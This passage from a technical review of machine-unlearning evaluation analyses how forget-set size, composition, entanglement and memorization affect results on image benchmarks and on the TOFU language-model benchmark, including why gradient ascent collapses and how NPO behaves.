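With only a few runs, the ranking of methods can also depend on whether one averages before or after computing the gaps. AMUN's forget accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 50% has a standard deviation of 3.75 points over three runs. Its reported gap of 1.84 is the mean of the three runs' gaps. Averaging the scores before comparing them with the retrained model gives a gap of only 1.02, because runs that are too high cancel out runs that are too low. ReGUn's gap hardly changes (1.46 instead of 1.48), so AMUN beats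 ReGUn by this calculation but loses to it on the reported gaps. Averaging the runs' gaps is the better practice, since a company would deploy one model, not the mean of three.

Which steps are repeated with new seeds matters as much as how many seeds are used. Repeating only the unlearning step from one original model misses the variation from training that model. Lanyon and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limitation of Evaluating Machine Unlearning Using Only a Single Training Seed*, found that some methods are highly sensitive to the original training seed, so this common practice can give unrepresentative results. Mirlach and colleagues did train several original models, but ReGUn's forget accuracy still had a standard deviation of 11.64 points with a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet and a 50% forget set. In that setting, ReGUn's average gap was 5.01 points, with a standard deviation of 2.51,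 and NegGrad+'s was only a tenth of a point larger.

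## Forget sets of the same size but different composition

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each of its ten classes, so a 10% forget set can be 5,000 random images or every image of an airplane. A model retrained without the random images misclassifies about 5% of them. Jia and colleagues found that a model retrained without a whole class misclassifies 100% of that class. The target forget accuracy for an unlearning method therefore differs by about 95 points between the two forget sets, even though they are the same size.

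### Random images and whole classes

A random deletion leaves about 4,500 airplanes to learn from. Once every airplane is gone, training works against the label. A classifier computes a score $z_c$ for each class $c$ and converts the scores into probabilities $p_c$. For a training image whose correct label is some other class, the loss $\ell$ changes with $z_c$ as

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_c} = p_c > 0$$

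so every such image pushes the airplane score down. With no airplanes in the data, nothing pushes it up. The finished model gives "airplane" almost no probability for any image, and it sorts airplanes into other classes, such as birds or ships.

The zero comes from the missing label, and the network may still be able to tell the class apart from others. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) reports retrained Swin-T models for ten different CIFAR-100 classes, each with 0% accuracy on the class it had never seen. An existing relearning attack, which tries to restore a deleted class, raised that accuracy to between 47% and 95%. The features learned from the other 99 classes evidently made much of this recovery possible.

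Some forget sets fall between the two extremes. In *Challenging Forgets*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) chose 10% of the ImageNet classes at random and deleted 90% of the images in each. A ResNet-18 retrained without those images misclassified 72.92% of them, compared with about 34% of the ordinary test images.

### Which test images count in a class sweep

A class sweep raises the number $k$ of deleted classes. Its test accuracy depends heavily on whether the test set still contains them. The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images per class, and a retrained model gets every image of a deleted class wrong, so on the full test set

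$$\mathrm{TA}_{\text{all}} = \frac{10-k}{10}\,\mathrm{TA}_{\text{kept}} \le \frac{10-k}{10}$$

where $\mathrm{TA}_{\text{kept}}$ is its accuracy on the classes that remain. A model that is 95% accurate on those classes would score 85.5% after one deletion and 47.5% after five, without having become any worse at the task it still has.

Accuracy may rise with $k$ if the experimenter drops the deleted classes from the test set, as Jia and colleagues do. A model choosing among five classes has fewer possible wrong answers than one choosing among ten, and once the dog class is deleted it can no longer mistake a cat for a dog. Each remaining class also keeps all its 5,000 training images, whereas random forgetting at 50% would leave about 2,500 per class. The learning curve for random deletion therefore doesn't apply to class sweeps.

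*On the Necessity of Output Distribution Reweighting for Effective Class Unlearning* (2025) reports accuracy separately for removed and retained classes. After its method removed five of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 75.8% to zero on those five and from 77.10% to 76.95% on the other 95. Accuracy on the full test set would have fallen from 77.0% to 73.1%, almost entirely because of the five removed classes.

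Keeping the deleted classes in the test set also distorts the average gap. A model that has forgotten nothing then differs from the retrained model in both forget accuracy and test accuracy, so the average includes the same failure twice.

Experiments that vary the number of deleted classes give different results even when they score the retained classes separately. With the reweighting method, retained accuracy stayed close to the original model's from one deleted class to ten. In *Unlearning via Sparse Representations* (2023), which also removed up to ten CIFAR-100 classes, retained accuracy began to fall sharply beyond six classes for one variant of the method and beyond eight for the other. Both papers use the original model as the reference, but a model retrained without the deleted classes would be better, because its accuracy on the remaining classes might be higher than the original's.

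### Choosing the forget set by optimization

Fan and colleagues, several of whom also developed SalUn, wanted to find the forget set of a given size that is hardest to unlearn. Their procedure gives each training image $z_i$ a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to the intended set size $m$. It then solves one optimization problem inside another:

$$\min_{w}\; \sum_i w_i\,\ell(\theta_u(w); z_i) + \gamma\lVert w\rVert^2 \quad\text{where}\quad \theta_u(w) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i \big[(1-w_i)\,\ell(\theta; z_i) - w_i\,\ell(\theta; z_i)\big]$$

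The inner problem produces an unlearned model $\theta_u(w)$ by lowering the loss on images with small weights and raising it on those with large weights. The outer problem is to find the weights that make unlearning fail, so that the loss on the chosen images stays low. The last term in the outer problem, with a small constant $\gamma$, keeps the optimization stable.

The outer step would normally need the derivative of the whole inner training run with respect to $w$. Fan and colleagues avoid this by using only the sign of each gradient in the inner updates. A tiny change in $w$ almost never flips a sign, so they treat that derivative as zero. The outer gradient for image $i$ is then $\ell(\theta_u; z_i) + 2\gamma w_i$, which shifts weight towards images that the model still classifies confidently after unlearning. They repeat this 20 times, with ten inner passes each time, and then select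 the $m$ images with the largest weights.

The table compares models retrained without these worst-case sets and without random sets on CIFAR-10, averaged over ten trials.

| Share removed | Forget error, random (%) | Forget error, worst case (%) | Test accuracy, random (%) | Test accuracy, worst case (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.85 | 0.00 | 93.17 | 93.45 |
| 5% | 5.92 | 0.00 | 94.51 | 94.67 |
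| 10% | 5.28 | 0.00 | 94.38 | 94.66 |
| 20% | 5.76 | 0.00 | 94.04 | 94.60 |

At 20%, the retrained model classifies every worst-case image correctly although it trained on none of them. Its test accuracy is also 0.56 points higher than after a random deletion, seven times the standard deviation of either figure. (The 1% row has a lower test accuracy than the 20% row, contrary to any learning curve, so something else probably differed in those runs.)

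The worst-case images are redundant because the model can learn to classify them from the remaining images, so deleting more of them barely lowers test accuracy. As the forget set grows from 5% to 20% of the training data, test accuracy falls by 0.07 points for worst-case sets and by 0.47 points for random ones. Random sets also include some unusual images that nothing else in the data can replace, while the optimized selection leaves those in place. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits where the task was to predict hair colour, a large share of the worst-case set was blonde women, a common and easily learned combination.

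The procedure found sets of redundant images, with zero forget error, that made up as much as 34% of CIFAR-10. Sets chosen with one network also had unusually low forget error when the researchers retrained a different network, so the redundancy is mostly a property of the data.

### What "worst case" means for the unlearning methods

Reversing the sign of the outer objective gives what Fan and colleagues call the easiest-case set. The next table shows average gaps for all three kinds of forget set at 10% of CIFAR-10. CF-k continues training on the retain set but updates only the last layer.

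| Method | Worst case | Random | Easiest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| CF-k | 0.08 | 4.36 | 27.24 |
| Fine-tuning | 1.37 | 2.00 | 9.10 |
| $\ell_1$-sparse | 1.72 | 2.31 | 10.48 |
| SalUn | 24.51 | 1.89 | 11.94 |
| Random relabelling | 24.88 | 4.38 | 11.40 |
| Boundary expanding | 34.70 | 4.28 | 17.77 |
| Boundary shrink | 37.22 | 6.84 | 16.94 |
| *Retrained model's forget error (%)* | *0.00* | *5.28* | *43.18* |

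CF-k leaves the original model almost unchanged, yet it gets a nearly perfect score on the worst-case set because the retrained model also recognizes all those images. On the easiest-case set, the retrained model misclassifies 43% of the images and CF-k only 0.1%. The two labels are therefore reversed for methods that forget too little, which match the retrained model better on the worst-case set than on the easiest-case set.

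Fan and colleagues call a forget set hard if the model still classifies its images correctly after unlearning. This doesn't mean that the images' influence is hard to remove. By their standard, even retraining fails on the worst-case set, and they suggest reconsidering whether retraining is the right definition of exact unlearning. But the retrained model was never trained on these images, so it has nothing to unlearn about them. The better conclusion is that accuracy on these images is useless as evidence of forgetting. Their membership attack is useless here too, because it classes practically all of these images as training data even for the retrained model.

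The worst-case sets expose a weakness in the relabelling methods. SalUn still classifies 99% of the worst-case images correctly, but the attack flags 96.43% of them as non-training data, compared with none for the retrained model. This difference accounts for 24.1 of the 24.5 points in SalUn's gap. Relabelling leaves the model with low confidence on the forgotten images, which is even more noticeable when the images are easy to classify. The two boundary methods do worse and lose about a fifth of their retain accuracy.

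For forget sets of 1% to 20%, composition affects SalUn's gap far more than size does. The gap stays between 1.44 and 2.54 for random sets in this range, but replacing the random 10% with the worst-case 10% multiplies it by 13.

### Entanglement at a fixed size

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, kept every forget set at 3,000 images and looked for properties that predict difficulty. One is entanglement, meaning how thoroughly the forget and retain sets mix inside the original model. They represent each image by $\phi_i$, the activations just before the final layer, and define

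$$\mathrm{ES} = \frac{\frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{i\in D_r}\lVert\phi_i-\mu_r\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{j\in D_f}\lVert\phi_j-\mu_f\rVert^2}{\frac12\left(\lVert\mu_r-\mu\rVert^2+\lVert\mu_f-\mu\rVert^2\right)}$$

where $\mu_r$, $\mu_f$ and $\mu$ are the mean activations of the retain set, the forget set and all the training data. The score is high when each set is widely spread but their centres are close together.

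To get sets with different entanglement scores, Zhao and colleagues sorted the images by distance from the overall centre. The 3,000 farthest images formed the low-entanglement set, and blocks further down the list formed the other two. On CIFAR-10, the three sets scored about 310, 1,077 and 1,612.

They introduced the tug-of-war score for this comparison, using plain rather than relative differences in accuracy. A perfect match scores 1. SCRUB, one of the methods in the table, trains the model to imitate the original on the retain set and depart from it on the forget set. Each cell lists the values for low, medium and high, in that order.

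| Model | Entanglement, CIFAR-10 | Memorization, CIFAR-10 | Memorization, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no unlearning | 0.944 / 0.928 / 0.759 | 0.988 / 0.723 / 0.231 | 0.983 / 0.516 / 0.026 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.952 / 0.923 / 0.908 | 0.933 / 0.884 / 0.760 | 0.974 / 0.830 / 0.768 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.941 / 0.920 / 0.800 | 0.965 / 0.831 / 0.661 | 0.986 / 0.917 / 0.889 |
| SCRUB | 0.944 / 0.939 / 0.920 | 0.988 / 0.923 / 0.780 | 0.982 / 0.761 / 0.594 |
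| SalUn | 0.783 / 0.656 / 0.618 | 0.774 / 0.758 / 0.886 | 0.964 / 0.564 / 0.538 |
| Random relabelling | 0.767 / 0.663 / 0.443 | 0.709 / 0.548 / 0.877 | 0.770 / 0.548 / 0.409 |
| *Retrained model's forget accuracy (%)* | *95.1 / 94.1 / 77.3* | *99.7 / 73.6 / 23.4* | *99.9 / 52.6 / 2.6* |

Every method scores lower as entanglement rises, though fine-tuning and SCRUB lose only a few hundredths. Zhao and colleagues suggest that relabelling loses the most because training the model on a wrong label for one image also changes its predictions for nearby retained images.

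The three sets differ in memorization as well as entanglement. Their mean memorization score, explained below, rises from 0.08 to 0.13 to 0.39, and the retrained model's forget accuracy drops to 77.3% on the last set. The original model is therefore further from its target on that set before unlearning begins.

The entanglement score also depends on the size of the forget set. Suppose that the activations of $N$ training images have variance $\sigma^2$ and that a random fraction $f$ is to go. The mean of the forget set then lies at a squared distance of about $\sigma^2(1-f)/(fN)$ from the overall mean, and the mean of the retain set at about $\sigma^2 f/((1-f)N)$. The numerator is about $2\sigma^2$, which gives

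$$\mathrm{ES}_{\text{random}} \approx \frac{4N}{\frac{1-f}{f}+\frac{f}{1-f}}$$

For a random set of 3,000 of the 45,000 images that Zhao and colleagues used for training, the formula gives a score of roughly 12,800. By their measure, even the "high" set is much less entangled than a typical random one. The formula gives about 1,800, 20,000 and 90,000 for random sets of 1%, 10% and 50% of the training images, although their composition is the same on average. Anyone using the score in a sweep should compare it with that of a random set of equal size.

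*Ascent Fails to Forget*, by Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), uses a simplified model to show how entanglement makes gradient ascent fail. In a form of logistic regression, each group of images depends on its own weight, and the unlearning method lowers the average loss on the retain set while raising it on the forget set. If the forget set takes the same share of every group, as a random set roughly does, their formulas give identical original and retrained weights. The method still drives every weight to zero, because lowering one loss and raising the other push equally hard in opposite directions on the same feature. If the forget set is one entire group, the retrained weight for that group is zero, and ascent at least starts by moving the weight in the right direction.

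Their experiments on CIFAR-10 also show that some small forget sets are much harder to unlearn than others. When the forget set contained the images that most influenced the model's predictions, neither gradient ascent nor its combination with gradient descent showed any sign of unlearning at any setting. For another selected set, which was only 0.2% of the data, some settings worked but took about a quarter of the computing needed for retraining.

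Average accuracy over the retain set can hide damage to examples entangled with the forget set. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) divides the retained examples into those closely related to the forget set and the rest. If the forget set is one subclass of a broader class, the other subclasses are in the closely related group, and a method could severely reduce accuracy on them without changing overall retain accuracy much.

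### Memorization at a fixed size

The other property that Zhao and colleagues tested is memorization, using an existing definition. An example's score is the probability that a model classifies it correctly after training on all the data, minus the same probability after training without that one example:

$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = \Pr_{\theta\sim A(D)}[\theta(x_i)=y_i] - \Pr_{\theta\sim A(D\setminus i)}[\theta(x_i)=y_i]$$

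$A$ is the training procedure, including its randomness. An ordinary photograph of a cat scores near 0, while a mislabelled or very odd image scores near 1 because the model predicts its given label only after training on it. The three forget sets contained the 3,000 images with the lowest scores, the 3,000 with scores closest to 0.5 and the 3,000 with the highest scores.

When the same number of CIFAR-100 images is deleted, the retrained model's forget accuracy can be 99.9% or 2.6%, depending on which images are deleted. Leaving the original model unchanged therefore scores almost perfectly in the first case but very poorly in the second. SalUn and random relabelling reverse this trend on CIFAR-10, where they score best on the highly memorized set because the low forget accuracy they produce matches that of the retrained model. On CIFAR-100 both score worst on that set, so relabelling does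 not always reverse the trend.

Entanglement doesn't explain these results. On CIFAR-10, the three memorization sets had entanglement scores of about 21,100, 32,800 and 14,700, in the same broad range as a random set, and the hardest set scored lowest.

*Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) also finds that more memorized examples are harder to unlearn, and that each method's effectiveness varies with the level of memorization. Chang and Khanna (2026), in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that stronger memorization makes forgetting easier, in their analysis of a small network. They study gradient descent on the retain set combined with gradient ascent on the forget set, and ask when the model moves away from its original solution. If examples from the two sets pull the weights in similar directions, the updates largely cancel and the model stays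 near that solution, which fits the findings on entanglement. Memorized examples are learned through their own peculiarities and have little in common with the rest, so their updates cancel less.

The two results are compatible because Chang and Khanna ask whether the model can leave its starting point, whereas Zhao and colleagues ask how close it ends up to the retrained model. On CIFAR-10's highly memorized set, fine-tuning cut the distance from a perfect tug-of-war score by 69%, from 0.769 to 0.240. On the medium set, it cut the distance by 58%, from 0.277 to 0.116. Fine-tuning made more progress on the highly memorized set but still ended further from a perfect score because it started much further away.

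Other properties may matter too. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) lists several from later work, including closeness to the decision boundary and the number of unlearning steps needed. It objects that these indicators are available only after unlearning. That is true of the number of steps, but researchers can calculate memorization and entanglement beforehand.

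### Designing a sweep around composition

Repeating a random draw doesn't reveal these effects. In Fan and colleagues' ten trials at 10%, the retrained model's forget error averaged 5.28%, with a standard deviation of 0.33 points. The worst-case set's error of 0% is 16 standard deviations below that average, and no practical number of random draws would come near it. Several draws per fraction still help estimate the average and its noise, but a sweep meant to cover difficult requests also needs deliberately chosen sets.

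For random sets, the experimenter can either draw each one independently or put the training images in one random order and take the first 1%, 10%, 50% and so on. Nested sets of this kind make differences between fractions less noisy. If one ignores changes in the retrained model itself, the choice of images contributes a variance to the difference in forget accuracy that is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n_1}-\frac{1}{n_2}\ \text{ (nested)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}-\frac{2}{N}\ \text{ (independent)}$$

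for sets of $n_1 < n_2$ images out of $N$. On CIFAR-10, nesting removes 80% of that variance between 40% and 50%, but only 20% between 10% and 50%. Its drawback is that an unusual first batch affects every point on the curve, so the best design repeats the whole nested sweep with several random orders.

Class sweeps need the same care, since CIFAR-10 has 45 possible pairs of classes and 252 possible sets of five. A curve based on a single deletion order mixes the effect of $k$ with the effect of which classes were deleted first.

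Sweeps over selected images also change the forget set's composition as it grows. Taking the most memorized 1%, then 10%, then 50% lowers the average memorization at every step. An experimenter can separate the effects of size and composition by sorting the images into bands by memorization and, at each size, taking the same proportion of every band. A forget set can consist entirely of extreme images only up to a certain size. On CIFAR-10, the images with zero forget error ran out at 34%, so a 50% forget set has to include others.

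This kind of matching would be impractical with true memorization scores, because computing them takes over 900 times as long as retraining the CIFAR-10 model. Zhao and Triantafillou (2024) tested faster substitutes in *Scalability of memorization-based machine unlearning*. The best was the probability that the model gives to the correct label, averaged over its training passes. Its rank correlation with memorization was −0.80 on CIFAR-10 and −0.91 on CIFAR-100, and computing it took 17% and 8% as long as one retraining run, respectively.

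## TOFU: forgetting 1%, 5% and 10% of fictitious authors in language models

The forget sets discussed so far consist of images, each with one correct label. A language model that has forgotten someone's biography can give many different wrong answers, refuse to answer or give part of the truth, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of forgetting. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built the *TOFU* benchmark for this case, and *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models. TOFU includes forget sets of 1%, 5% and 10% of the data, so any paper that reports results for all three has run a small sweep of forget-set sizes.

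TOFU stands for Task of Fictitious Unlearning. GPT-4 generated 200 fictitious authors and 20 question-answer pairs about each, 4,000 pairs in all. Because the authors don't exist, a model can only have learned about them from this dataset. The 1%, 5% and 10% forget sets cover 2, 10 and 20 authors, or 40, 200 and 400 pairs. Each set includes all the pairs about its authors, so the unit of deletion is a person, as in a privacy request.

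The original model is a pretrained Llama-2-7B, or the smaller Phi-1.5, fine-tuned for five passes on all 4,000 pairs. Fine-tuning raised Llama's ROUGE score, which measures how much of the reference answer reappears in the model's answer, from 0.36 to 0.98. The retrained model is the same pretrained model fine-tuned on the retain set only, so this reference takes little compute to produce. The equivalent for facts learned in pretraining would require repeating the pretraining, which takes too much compute to be practical.

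### Truth ratio, model utility and forget quality

The benchmark's basic measurement is the truth ratio, which compares the probability a model gives to wrong answers with the probability it gives to a right one. For the question of which genre the invented author Carmen Montenegro writes in, the right answer is historical fiction and a wrong one is romance. GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase $\tilde a$ of each right answer and five wrong answers $\hat a_i$ in a similar format. For a question $q$,

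$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat a_i \mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

where $|a|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, and the exponent keeps long answers from looking improbable merely because they are long. A low ratio means that the model favours the truth. Using a paraphrase matters because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording in the training data.

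Model utility measures what the model can still do. It combines three scores (answer probability, ROUGE and a rescaled truth ratio) on each of three sets of questions, about the retained authors, real authors and general world facts. The benchmark takes the harmonic mean of these nine numbers, so one very low score lowers the result sharply. If eight of them were 0.9 and the ninth 0.01, their ordinary average would be 0.80 but their harmonic mean only 0.08.

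Forget quality measures how closely the unlearned model resembles the retrained one. Each model produces a truth ratio for every question in the forget set, and a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the two lists. Its statistic is the largest gap between their cumulative distributions:

$$D = \max_x\,|F_U(x) - F_R(x)|$$

Here $F_U(x)$ is the share of questions for which the unlearned model's truth ratio is at most $x$, and $F_R(x)$ is the same share for the retrained model. A distance of 0.15 means that the two shares differ by 15 percentage points at some value of $x$. Forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both lists came from the same distribution. Researchers usually count a value above 0.05 as success, although it only means the test did not detect a difference.

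### The first baselines

Maini and colleagues tried four methods. Gradient ascent works as it does for images, and gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set. KL minimization also runs gradient ascent on the forget set, but keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original model's. Preference optimization trains the model to answer questions in the forget set with phrases such as "I'm not sure", and also includes ordinary training on the retain set.

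None of the unlearning methods worked well in early 2024. With a 1% forget set, Llama's utility looked stable, but its forget quality never exceeded 0.01. At 5%, several runs ended with high forget quality but badly damaged models. Every method greatly reduced utility at 5% and 10%, and some models produced gibberish after only two passes. One answer about an author's career ended in "running running running". The damage was greatest on data similar to the forget set. When gradient difference removed 5% of the authors, ROUGE fell sharply on the retained authors, fell less on real authors, and barely changed on world facts.

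The number of updates explains at least part of this pattern. Every method made five passes over the forget set in batches of 32 pairs, with at most one retained pair for each forgotten one, or about 6 updates at 1%, 31 at 5% and 62 at 10%. Every method therefore got more updates as the forget set grew, whereas in some image sweeps fine-tuning got fewer. Maini and colleagues chose this rule so that computation would grow in proportion to the size of the forget set, and they concede that it may not be optimal.

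TOFU also suggests that very small portions of the data may be easier to unlearn, because forget quality rose at 1% with little loss of utility. But the 1% runs had only six updates, the first one or two at a reduced learning rate, so utility had little time to fall. On Phi-1.5, no method exceeded a forget quality of 0.05 at 1% even after ten passes, so more training alone was not enough. A fairer comparison would give every forget set the same range of update counts and plot utility against forget quality for each.

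### How the number of questions changes forget quality

The p-value depends on the number of questions as well as on the distance between the distributions. The test's rejection rule, which Maini and colleagues give in an appendix, finds a difference at significance level $\alpha$ if

$$D > \sqrt{-\tfrac12\ln\tfrac{\alpha}{2}}\;\sqrt{\frac{n+m}{nm}}$$

where $n$ and $m$ are the lengths of the two lists. The p-value is the smallest $\alpha$ that satisfies this. Both models answer the same questions, so $n = m$, and solving for $\alpha$ gives

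$$p \approx 2e^{-nD^2}$$

This is the first term of a series. The table uses the full series, but the next term, $-2e^{-4nD^2}$, matters only when $p$ is large. The number of questions is in the exponent, so the p-value falls rapidly as questions are added, even if the distance stays constant.

| Questions scored | Forget quality when $D = 0.15$ | Largest distance that still passes at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
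| 40 (1% forget set) | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| 200 (5%) | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 300 | 0.002 | 0.11 |
| 400 (10%) | 0.0002 | 0.10 |

A model at a distance of 0.15 passes comfortably at 1% and fails at 5% and 10%. The table includes a row for 300 because the standard evaluation scores a random sample of at most 300 pairs, as *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) explains. The published p-values at 10% are also consistent with 300 questions, not 400.

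This effect appears in the benchmark's own sanity checks. Maini and colleagues compared the retrained Llama models with two models that had not undergone unlearning: the original model, fine-tuned on all 200 authors, and the pretrained model, which was not trained on any of them. The distances below follow from the reported p-values.

| Model compared with the retrained model | | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
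| Original model | Forget quality | $5.0\times10^{-4}$ | $4.7\times10^{-15}$ | $1.1\times10^{-19}$ |
| | Distance $D$ | 0.450 | 0.405 | 0.380 |
| Pretrained model | Forget quality | 0.165 | 0.030 | 0.003 |
| | Distance $D$ | 0.250 | 0.145 | 0.147 |

The original model's forget quality falls by more than 15 orders of magnitude as the forget set grows, although the model itself is unchanged and its distance from the reference shrinks slightly. The pretrained model was not trained on any of the fictitious authors, yet it passes at 1% and fails at 5% and 10%. From 5% to 10%, its forget quality drops tenfold while its distance from the reference stays the same. A graph of forget quality against forget-set size would therefore slope steeply downwards even if the difficulty of forgetting had not changed.

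### What can be compared across sizes

The distance is a better measure than the p-value, but it also depends somewhat on sample size. The largest gap between two independent samples of size $n$ from the same distribution averages about $1.23/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.19 for 40 questions, 0.09 for 200 and 0.07 for 300. A distance of 0.15 could therefore be pure noise when forgetting 1% of authors, but is hard to explain as noise when forgetting 10%.

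Maini and colleagues also compared retrained models with each other, which gives a more direct estimate of the noise. On the 40 pairs of the 1% forget set, comparing the models retrained on 90% and 99% of the data gave a p-value of 0.7659, which corresponds to a distance of 0.15. On the 200 pairs of the 5% set, the distance between the models retrained on 90% and 95% was 0.06.

These distances are smaller than independent sampling would produce on average, as expected when both models answer the same questions and tend to do badly on the same ones. The test assumes independent lists, so its p-values are probably too high. The questions are also not independent, because 20 of them concern each author. The 1% result is based on two fictitious authors, and a different pair might give a different result.

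Scoring the same number of questions at every size would remove the problem without more training. An experimenter could draw two authors at random from the 5% or 10% forget set, compute the distance on their 40 question-answer pairs, and average over many draws. The same calculation for two retrained models would provide the baseline.

Averages over the forget set can also be compared across forget set sizes, since more questions make an average more precise without pushing it up or down. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) finds that its method's ROUGE scores at 5% and 10% are closer to the retrained model's than those of any baseline. The baselines scored far lower than the retrained model because most of their answers were nonsense. At 1%, the method has a forget quality of 0.99, or a distance of 0.10 from the retrained model, which is as close as two of the retrained models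 are to each other.

### Why gradient ascent collapses

Zhang and colleagues traced the poor results of the first baselines to gradient ascent. With a 1% forget set, forget quality peaked at the sixth update and then fell drastically. With 5% and 10% sets, it also rose at first but stayed below 0.05, then dropped to almost zero. Utility also collapsed, and the model wrote gibberish.

The cause is that gradient ascent doesn't ease off when it has succeeded. Suppose a classifier gives the right answer a probability $p$, based on a score $z$ for that answer. Gradient ascent pushes $z$ down with a force proportional to

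$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z} = 1 - p$$

The force of gradient ascent is 0.02 at $p = 0.98$ and close to 1 once the example is forgotten. Ordinary training slows down as it approaches its goal, but gradient ascent speeds up. It then continues at full strength because the loss has no upper limit at which it would stop.

Their alternative, Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), adapts a technique for training models on human preferences between pairs of answers. It treats each forgotten answer as the rejected one and leaves out the preferred one. The loss to be minimized is

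$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\!\left[\log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_o(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the current model gives to answer $y$ to question $x$, $\pi_o$ is the original model's, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient with each example multiplied by a weight:

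$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta} + \pi_o^{\beta}}$$

At the start the two models are identical, so $W = 1$ and NPO behaves exactly like gradient ascent. As an answer becomes less likely, its weight shrinks towards zero. A hundredfold drop in probability reduces the weight to 0.02 with $\beta = 1$, but only to 0.77 with $\beta = 0.1$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

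Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a logistic regression whose forgotten examples barely overlap, gradient ascent moves the model away from its starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves it only in proportion to the logarithm of that number. The proof doesn't explain why larger forget sets do more damage. With a fixed number of passes and a fixed batch size, each example changes the model by about the same amount whatever the size of the set, and in the proof these changes hardly interfere with each other. In TOFU, answers about different authors share grammar and sentence patterns, so the changes probably add up, and unlearning 100 authors produces many more of them in the same directions. At 50% forgetting, ten passes take 625 updates, a hundred times as many as gradient ascent needed to reach its peak at 1%.

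### From 1% to 90% with NPO

Zhang and colleagues extended TOFU's forget sets well beyond 10%. The limit is 90%, because the benchmark keeps 400 pairs out of every forget set to measure what the model retains. The table covers NPO combined with ordinary training on the retain set. Its third column assumes one retained pair for each forgotten pair, as in the original benchmark.

| Forget set | Updates in ten passes | Passes over the retain set | Forget quality |
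|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12 | 0.1 | Nearly perfect |
| 5% | 62 | 0.5 | Above 0.05 |
| 10% | 125 | 1.1 | Above 0.05 |
| 20% | 250 | 2.5 | Above 0.05 |
| 30% | 375 | 4.3 | Above 0.05 |
| 50% | 625 | 10 | About 0.001 by default, above 0.05 after tuning |
| 90% | 1,125 | 90 | Above 0.05 after tuning |

Some of the older methods also passed at 1%, but from 5% upwards only versions of NPO did. At 20% and 30%, only the version with retain-set training passed. For 50% and 90%, the researchers tuned the weight of the retain-set loss to 5 and 12 times that of the forgetting loss, respectively. Model utility then stayed above 0.55 in both cases.

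The sample-size problem does not affect the results from 10% upwards. For the larger forget sets, Zhang and colleagues computed truth ratios on the 400 pairs of the standard 10% set to avoid generating new wrong answers and paraphrases, so the number of questions stays constant. With 300 of them scored, a forget quality of 0.001 corresponds to a distance of roughly 0.16, and passing requires a distance of at most about 0.11. The default settings therefore did not fail catastrophically at 50%. However, the test covers only a fifth of what the model was supposed to forget at 50%, and a ninth at 90%.

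The retain weight affected forgetting as well as utility. At 10%, raising the weight from 0 to 2 improved forget quality, but raising it to 5 made forget quality worse. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that training on retained pairs preserves the general form of an answer while NPO removes the facts. The result resembles a retrained model, which also answers questions about unknown authors fluently but wrongly. A weight of 5 worked at 50%, so using one fixed weight throughout would have made NPO look worse on either small or large forget sets. The settings for SalUn and ReGUn on images also had to change with the size of the forget set.

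The third column of the table is a reason for caution about the utility scores, because it shows that the model sees the retained pairs more often as the forget set grows. At 1%, the model sees only a tenth of them during unlearning, and at 50% it sees all of them ten times. At 90%, the only retained pairs left are the 400 that the benchmark uses to measure retention, and the model sees each about 90 times. High utility on those authors is therefore unsurprising, although the scores on real authors and world facts remain informative.

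So much training also removes the saving in compute over retraining. Fine-tuning a new model on the retain set takes five passes, or $20{,}000(1-f)$ pairs, where $f$ is the forget fraction. Ten passes of NPO with equally many retained pairs take $80{,}000f$. The two are equal at 20%, and at 50% unlearning processes four times as many pairs as retraining. The experiment is still useful because fine-tuning here stands in for pretraining, which takes vastly more compute. The results at 50% and 90% are evidence that the method stays stable, but they give no reason to choose it over retraining on this dataset.

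In the original comparison of methods at 1%, 5% and 10%, Zhang and colleagues also plot each method at the epoch where its forget quality peaks, averaged over five seeds. This favours gradient ascent, whose peak is brief, but it still lost the comparison. In practice, finding the peak would require the retrained model. The stopping point matters less for NPO, which levels off after several epochs.

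*Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) supports the diagnosis. It reran the three standard forget-set sizes on Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5. Gradient difference caused the models to lose much of their utility, and replacing its gradient-ascent term with a different loss largely prevented this.

### Does difficulty rise steadily from 1% to 10%?

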